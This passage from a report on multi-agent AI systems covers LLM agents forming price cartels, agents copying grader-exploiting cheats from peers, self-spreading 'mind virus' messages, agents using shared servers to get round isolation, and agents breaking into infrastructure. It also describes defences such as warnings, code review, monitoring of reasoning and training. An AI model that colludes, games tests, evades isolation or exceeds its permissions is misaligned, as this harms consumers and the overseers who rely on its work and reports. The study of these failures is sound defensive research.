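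Using identical agents is therefore not enough to keep prices high. The way a company sets up its agents also matters. This may be partly because an agent with the full history can see how its competitor reacts to a price change, while a summary leaves out much of that. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the effect of the setup.

Bichler and colleagues also found a case that looks like collusion but almost certainly isn't. They tested a much simpler pricing program called UCB, which tries out prices and favours those that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When two copies competed, their prices stayed near the maximum. UCB learns only from its own profits and never uses its competitor's price, so neither copy could have imitated the other's price or deliberately punished a cut. The most likely explanation is parallel conduct. Two copies that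 start out the same and receive similar results tend to try the same prices at the same time, so they rarely learn that undercutting is profitable.

### Incentives and training

Agents that can talk to each other can form a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to keep prices up, even if they run on different models. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on prices in a simulated market. They were not instructed to collude, but profit was their only goal. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave under that single goal, and a company could instruct its agents differently.

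Agents do not always collude, even when they have a strong incentive to. Anderson reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation where agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed the cartels to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the cartels disappeared, although agents could still have earned more by fixing prices.

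## Measures that reduce copying

Anthropic eliminated the cartels by changing how it trained the model. Most organisations that run agents can't retrain them, but they can control what the agents read and who checks their work. A measure against copying should block bad influence without blocking good influence, but most block some of both.

### What an agent loses by ignoring its peers

Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own. If it responds to its peers roughly as Hussain and Nielbo's models did on MMLU exam questions, it corrects about 60% of its wrong answers when the peers agree on the right one, and abandons about 23% of its right answers when they agree on a wrong one.

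In a competent group, the peers might offer the correct answer to 20 of the 30 questions the agent got wrong and contradict 10 of its 70 right answers. The agent gains 12 right answers, loses about 2 and ends with about 80. In a poor group, the peers might offer the correct answer to only 5 of the 30 questions and contradict 50 of the 70 right answers. The agent then gains 3 right answers, loses 11 or 12 and ends with about 62.

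Suppose a measure halves both the harmful rate and the helpful rate. The agent then ends with about 75 in the competent group, which is worse than before, and 66 in the poor group, which is better. A measure is sure to help only if it lowers the harmful rate without changing the helpful one. Such measures seem to be rare. According to the title of Hussain and Nielbo's study, the ways of reducing conformity "lie on a single resistance–receptivity frontier", so more resistance to wrong peers comes with less openness to right ones.

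### Collecting answers first

The simplest measure is to have every agent record an answer before it sees anyone else's. This preserves the private evidence that is lost in a cascade, and in Choi and colleagues' tests a plain vote usually beat a debate. The agents can still talk afterwards, and the recorded answers show which agents changed their minds.

The same idea works for code. Hu and colleagues had four agents, one of them trained to cheat, solve each problem separately. An aggregator model then read all four submissions, along with a weak grader's verdicts, and wrote the final version. The analysis covered problems where the cheating agent's submission had passed the grader. When an honest agent's submission had also passed, the final version contained the cheat in under 1% of cases for each of the 14 aggregators. When no honest submission had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the cheat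 in 23% of cases with one source and 43% with the other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept it in 35% and 13%. Most of the other aggregators stayed close to zero.

Having agents work separately takes more compute because every agent does the whole job. It also fails when each agent has only some of the facts, as in Anthropic's test with the job candidates, because no agent can work out the answer alone.

Less obviously, agents can make the same mistake without any contact. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so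 the group clearly had a lot of knowledge that voting did not bring out.

### The effective number of voters

A standard statistical formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of a group. Suppose each of n agents is right with probability p, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if the two agents err independently and 1 if they always fail together.

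The share of agents that are right varies from question to question. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of that share by adding up the n agents' own variances, each p(1 − p), and the n(n − 1) covariances between them, each ρp(1 − p):

variance = [np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p)] ÷ n² = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

For m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p) ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent voters:

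effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10 agents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective number is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Another 10 agents would raise it only to 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that it cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here, however many agents join. Halving the correlation among the original 10 would raise it to 3.1.

The formula treats every pair of agents as equally correlated, which is rarely true when some share a developer. It also measures how steady the group's average is, not how accurate it is, and agents that share a false belief will have a steady average that is wrong. It gives the same result whether the correlation comes from shared training or from copying, so measuring the effect of copying requires comparing the correlation before and after the agents talk.

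### How much models from different developers differ

Mixing model families helps only to the extent that they make different errors, and models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

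Using different suppliers made little difference on Helm. When two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after adjustment for company and design. A team that wants its models to make different errors may therefore have to accept less accurate ones.

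Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because even unrelated test-takers would often choose the same wrong option when it is more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, which would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues' percentages can't serve as ρ in the formula. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas ρ measures whether they fail on the same questions.

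Newer studies estimate how many independent voters a group of models is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models marking other models' work were worth about two. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) estimated that 17 models from eight families, all able to read both images and text, were worth between 2.5 and 3.6.

Some published figures probably exaggerate the problem. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on a correlation of about 0.52. But it measures the correlation between the models' answers rather than their errors, so five models that were always right would count as one because they would always agree.

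*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If three forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they are all off by 0.7 in the same direction. A high correlation therefore partly reflects how hard the future is to predict.

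### Getting more out of a mixture

Voting first within each model family and then between families can reduce the effect of shared errors, because a developer with many models can't outvote the rest. Bugaud tested this on questions that the best model had answered correctly but a correlated majority had got wrong. Accuracy on these questions rose from zero to between 18% and 26%. They made up only 1.5% to 6.5% of each test, so this gain adds less than 2 percentage points to overall accuracy.

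Selecting models for their differences also gives a small gain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, for example 9.0 instead of 9.9 per 100 on a harder version of MMLU. On the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they more often failed to settle on an answer.

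A simpler measure is to give copies of one model different strategies, such as "work backwards" or "small cases first". *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics and reports that it did not work, and that choosing a more capable model mattered much more.

All of this concerns errors that agents share before they interact. Diversity is a weaker defence against contagion, because models can influence models from other families. In Hu and colleagues' study, a small Qwen model led models from Google and Anthropic to cheat. A mixed team is still more likely to include a model that resists.

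### Fewer connections

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Han, Tan and colleagues tested how the layout of a group affects its accuracy. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In the star layout, six agents reported to a central agent, which made the final judgement. In the other layouts, each agent exchanged answers with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

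A formula combined each agent's own answer with its neighbours'. It counts "false" as 1 and "true" as 0, and weights each answer by the confidence that the agent stated:

score = [α × own confidence × own answer + (1 − α) × sum of (neighbour's confidence × answer)] ÷ [α × own confidence + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' confidences]

The agent answers "false" if the score is at least 0.5. At α = 0 it counts only its neighbours' answers, and at α = 1 only its own. Between these values, the effect of α depends on the number of neighbours. With α = 0.75 and equal confidence, an agent with six neighbours switches only if at least five of them disagree with it. An agent with two neighbours switches only if they are clearly more confident than it is.

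These are the results for GPT-4o, as percentages of claims judged correctly:

| Layout | α = 0 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (central agent) | 69 | 82 | 77 |
| Two neighbours each | 70 | 79 | 78 |
| Everyone connected | 74 | 85 | 80 |

A weight of 0.75 gave the highest accuracy in every layout and with all three models (the other two were GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B). Agents did worse both when they deferred completely and when they relied only on themselves, which is direct evidence of the trade-off. Some of the differences in accuracy are small compared with the standard errors, which Han and colleagues report only as below 9 points. The last column may also not represent full independence, because those groups still took three to five rounds on average to become unanimous. The formula can't explain this if every agent keeps its own answer.

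Han and colleagues warn that dense connections speed up agreement and so raise the risk that a group becomes confidently wrong. With α = 0.75, GPT-4o groups took 5.1 rounds to agree when each agent had two neighbours and 3.4 when all agents were connected to each other. Removing connections may therefore leave more time to catch an error, but in these tests the fully connected groups were more accurate on average. A star network's weakness is that its result depends heavily on how good the central agent is.

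A sparse layout helps more against messages designed to spread. In one version of their coding team, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the agent with a cause write to only one teammate, who could write to all the others. The cause then spread much less, mostly because it failed to spread from that teammate to the others, though in some trials it did. The researchers had selected these messages in teams where all the agents could write to each other. Messages they selected for passing along a chain lasted much longer, so an attacker who knows the layout could probably do better.

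Messages also seem to spread less in crowded channels. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of the social network Moltbook, their usual method of selecting messages produced none that spread. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and the agents trusted posts less than direct messages. The researchers had moderate success only with a program that overwrote an agent's self-description file when the agent ran it. Making that file read-only might block this route and the one most of their action seeds used, but it would also prevent agents from updating their own instructions.

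### When isolation leaks

Isolating agents completely should stop contagion, but it's hard to do. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, and in many training runs it gave them no way to send messages. But on 12 May 2026, an agent left a note on a software server they shared, asking the others for a missing file. Agents can pass messages this way through any service that several of them can read from and write to.

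Clearing the server in July removed the messages but left the route open, and agents soon built new boards. OpenAI has since announced more strongly isolated virtual computers for its agents, and controls meant to prevent a single breach from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It also plans to test these barriers continuously by having its own models attack them.

Isolating agents also prevents useful communication. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing task, groups that could not send messages achieved less than a quarter as much as groups that could.

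### Warnings in the standing instructions

The most successful measure in any of these studies, and one of the easiest to apply, was a paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to an agent's self-description. It warned of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Agents with the warning almost never took up a message that told them to perform an action and pass the message on. The protection held even when the researchers selected new messages by testing them on warned agents.

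Some warned agents also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to remove the harmful text from its own files. One agent persuaded in this way wrote itself a note to question its files and to consult other agents when unsure. If it had ignored its peers altogether, it would have kept the text.

Telling agents that they were on a social network, without an explicit warning, also lowered the rate substantially. But agents that distrusted the sender did not always reject the harmful part of the message. One agent refused to save or forward the text, yet offered to review and possibly use the installation command in it. The message was designed to get agents to use that command.

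These results may not extend to wrong answers or cheats in code, which lack an easily recognised sign that an agent can be warned about, such as a request to be copied into its instructions. The infection rates also don't show whether warned agents refused legitimate requests to save or share something.

### Warnings from a teammate

Vaid found that warnings worked less reliably against copied cheating. The warning was a team chat message in which an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. When the cheat in the shared record had no label, the warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a later experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

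In Vaid's experiment, a teammate's warning about a cheat had little effect when the grading system accepted the cheat. Vaid concludes that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat and largely fails afterwards, but the experiment varied the label rather than the timing and had no condition in which a warning was followed by acceptance.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the mind virus experiments, nothing in the context contradicted the warning. In Vaid's experiments, the agents had a rule against cheating in their instructions and a warning in the chat, but the record showed that the system accepted cheats.

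A second warning reduced cheating further. When agents were shown a record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The cheating in the record was unlabelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second warning would also work when the record marks the cheating as accepted.

Warnings also reduced cheating in the large networks of 256 agents. After three rounds, 12% of the live agents were cheating when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. But a note placed in the record, above an honest agent's code, had little effect. When the same record contained an accepted cheat, 78 of 84 agents still cheated with the note, compared with 81 without it. The "accepted" label may matter more here than the warning's placement, since chat warnings were also weak against accepted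 cheats.

A warning that names the faulty test gives agents information about the test, reminds them of the rule and shows that a teammate disapproves. In another of Vaid's experiments, a note admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying even though no teammate expressed disapproval, so part of the warning's effect probably comes from the information.

To prevent false acceptances, Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't see and so can't easily special-case. Someone has to write good hidden tests, though, and a faulty one would reject honest work.

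### Reviewing the code

Another way to check code is to read it instead of running it. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in teams where a planner trained to cheat gave its plans to honest coders. In self-review, the coder had to check before each submission whether its code solved the problem or exploited the grader, and rewrite it if necessary. This lowered the cheating rate of every coder tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

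In the other version, a separate model accepted or rejected each submission. The models used as reviewers blocked most cheats. When the team received rejections as feedback, every reviewer reduced the share of problems that ended in a cheat, and several brought it to zero or close to it. But even those reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

Telling the reviewers that all automated tests had passed made most of them worse at spotting cheats. A reviewer that has seen the test results no longer judges the work independently of them. Reviewers may also share the author's errors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

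Whether review stops cheating from spreading depends on both kinds of mistake. Hu and colleagues extended their propagation factor R, which is above 1 when rare cheats become more common from one agent to the next. If the reviewer lets through a share c of the cheats and a share g of the other passing submissions, the factor becomes:

R with review = R × c ÷ g

The estimated R for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems is 3.4. A reviewer that accepts 10% of cheats and 90% of honest work lowers it to 3.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.38, and cheating dies out. A stricter reviewer that also accepts 10% of cheats but only 30% of honest work lowers it to just 3.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.13, and cheating still spreads. Rejecting honest work wastes effort and also helps cheating spread, because it removes honest examples that would have made cheats a smaller share of the accepted work.

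The formula assumes that later agents never see rejected work. In Vaid's test of an AI reviewer, rejected cheats stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. Removing rejected work from the record is the obvious remedy, but Vaid leaves it for future research. It would also leave teams with no record of what had failed, so some might repeat the same mistakes.

Review also needs someone with the authority to act on what it finds, such as the named safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

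### Reinforcing an agent's own traits

Warnings and reviews target particular kinds of content. Chang and colleagues instead tried to keep an agent's general character stable during games with a malicious player. Before the game, they asked the agent up to 1,000 yes/no questions about each of 12 traits and selected the traits that matched at least 85% of its answers. During the game, they repeated its system prompt before every turn and added statements expressing those traits, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect.

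The table shows how many percentage points the neutral agent's scores changed over the game when one opponent was malicious.

| Model and trait | No measure | Prompt repeated | Prompt repeated with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Machiavellianism | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Machiavellianism | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Machiavellianism | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeableness | −32 | −46 | −6 |
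| DeepSeek V3.2, agreeableness | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, agreeableness | +3 | −9 | +7 |

Repeating the prompt alone made all six scores worse, while adding the traits removed most or all of the harm. Chang and colleagues report that the version with traits did better in 33 of 40 comparisons. Some drift remained; for example, Llama's rate of agreement that the end justifies the means was still 20 points higher after the game than before. The fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, changed little under any condition.

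Repeating the prompt probably did harm because the prompt told the agent to be competitive. Repeating a prompt about honesty or care might well have had the opposite effect, so this result is a poor reason to avoid repeating prompts in general.

The scores are also weaker evidence for the traits than they appear, because the added statements came from the same set of questions that measured the result. An agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably say so when asked, whatever it does in the game. In three of the four models, agents given the traits won more often than agents given only the repeated prompt, so the method did not make them helpless, but winning doesn't show that they behaved better. The method also preserves whatever strong traits a model starts with, so it would not help with a model whose character was already bad.

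### Training agents whom to trust

Developers can try to train models to resist copying. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI announced that it was building exercises to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Other exercises will reward a model for staying within its task and permissions when it meets persuasive peers or finds exposed login details. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This last change addresses the impossible tasks that led the agents in the July incident to look for help.

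The announcement gives no measurements of how well this training works. Its one result on safeguards outside the model comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident. In that test, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that the set-up matters a great deal, but the test did not measure copying between agents.

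OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying that incident, so a new kind of attack may be harder to catch. Monitoring doesn't make agents less likely to copy each other, but it can help staff stop them before many other agents have seen what they did.

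The hard part of the training is teaching a model to tell authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. The agent that resumed its attack after reading "GO" had stopped because of its own doubts, and the message did not show whether its sender had the right to give that order. Developers could reserve a channel for authorised messages, but a model trained to disregard all other messages would miss useful advice, which often comes from agents with no authority. For example, the warnings that cut cheating in Vaid's teams came from ordinary teammates.
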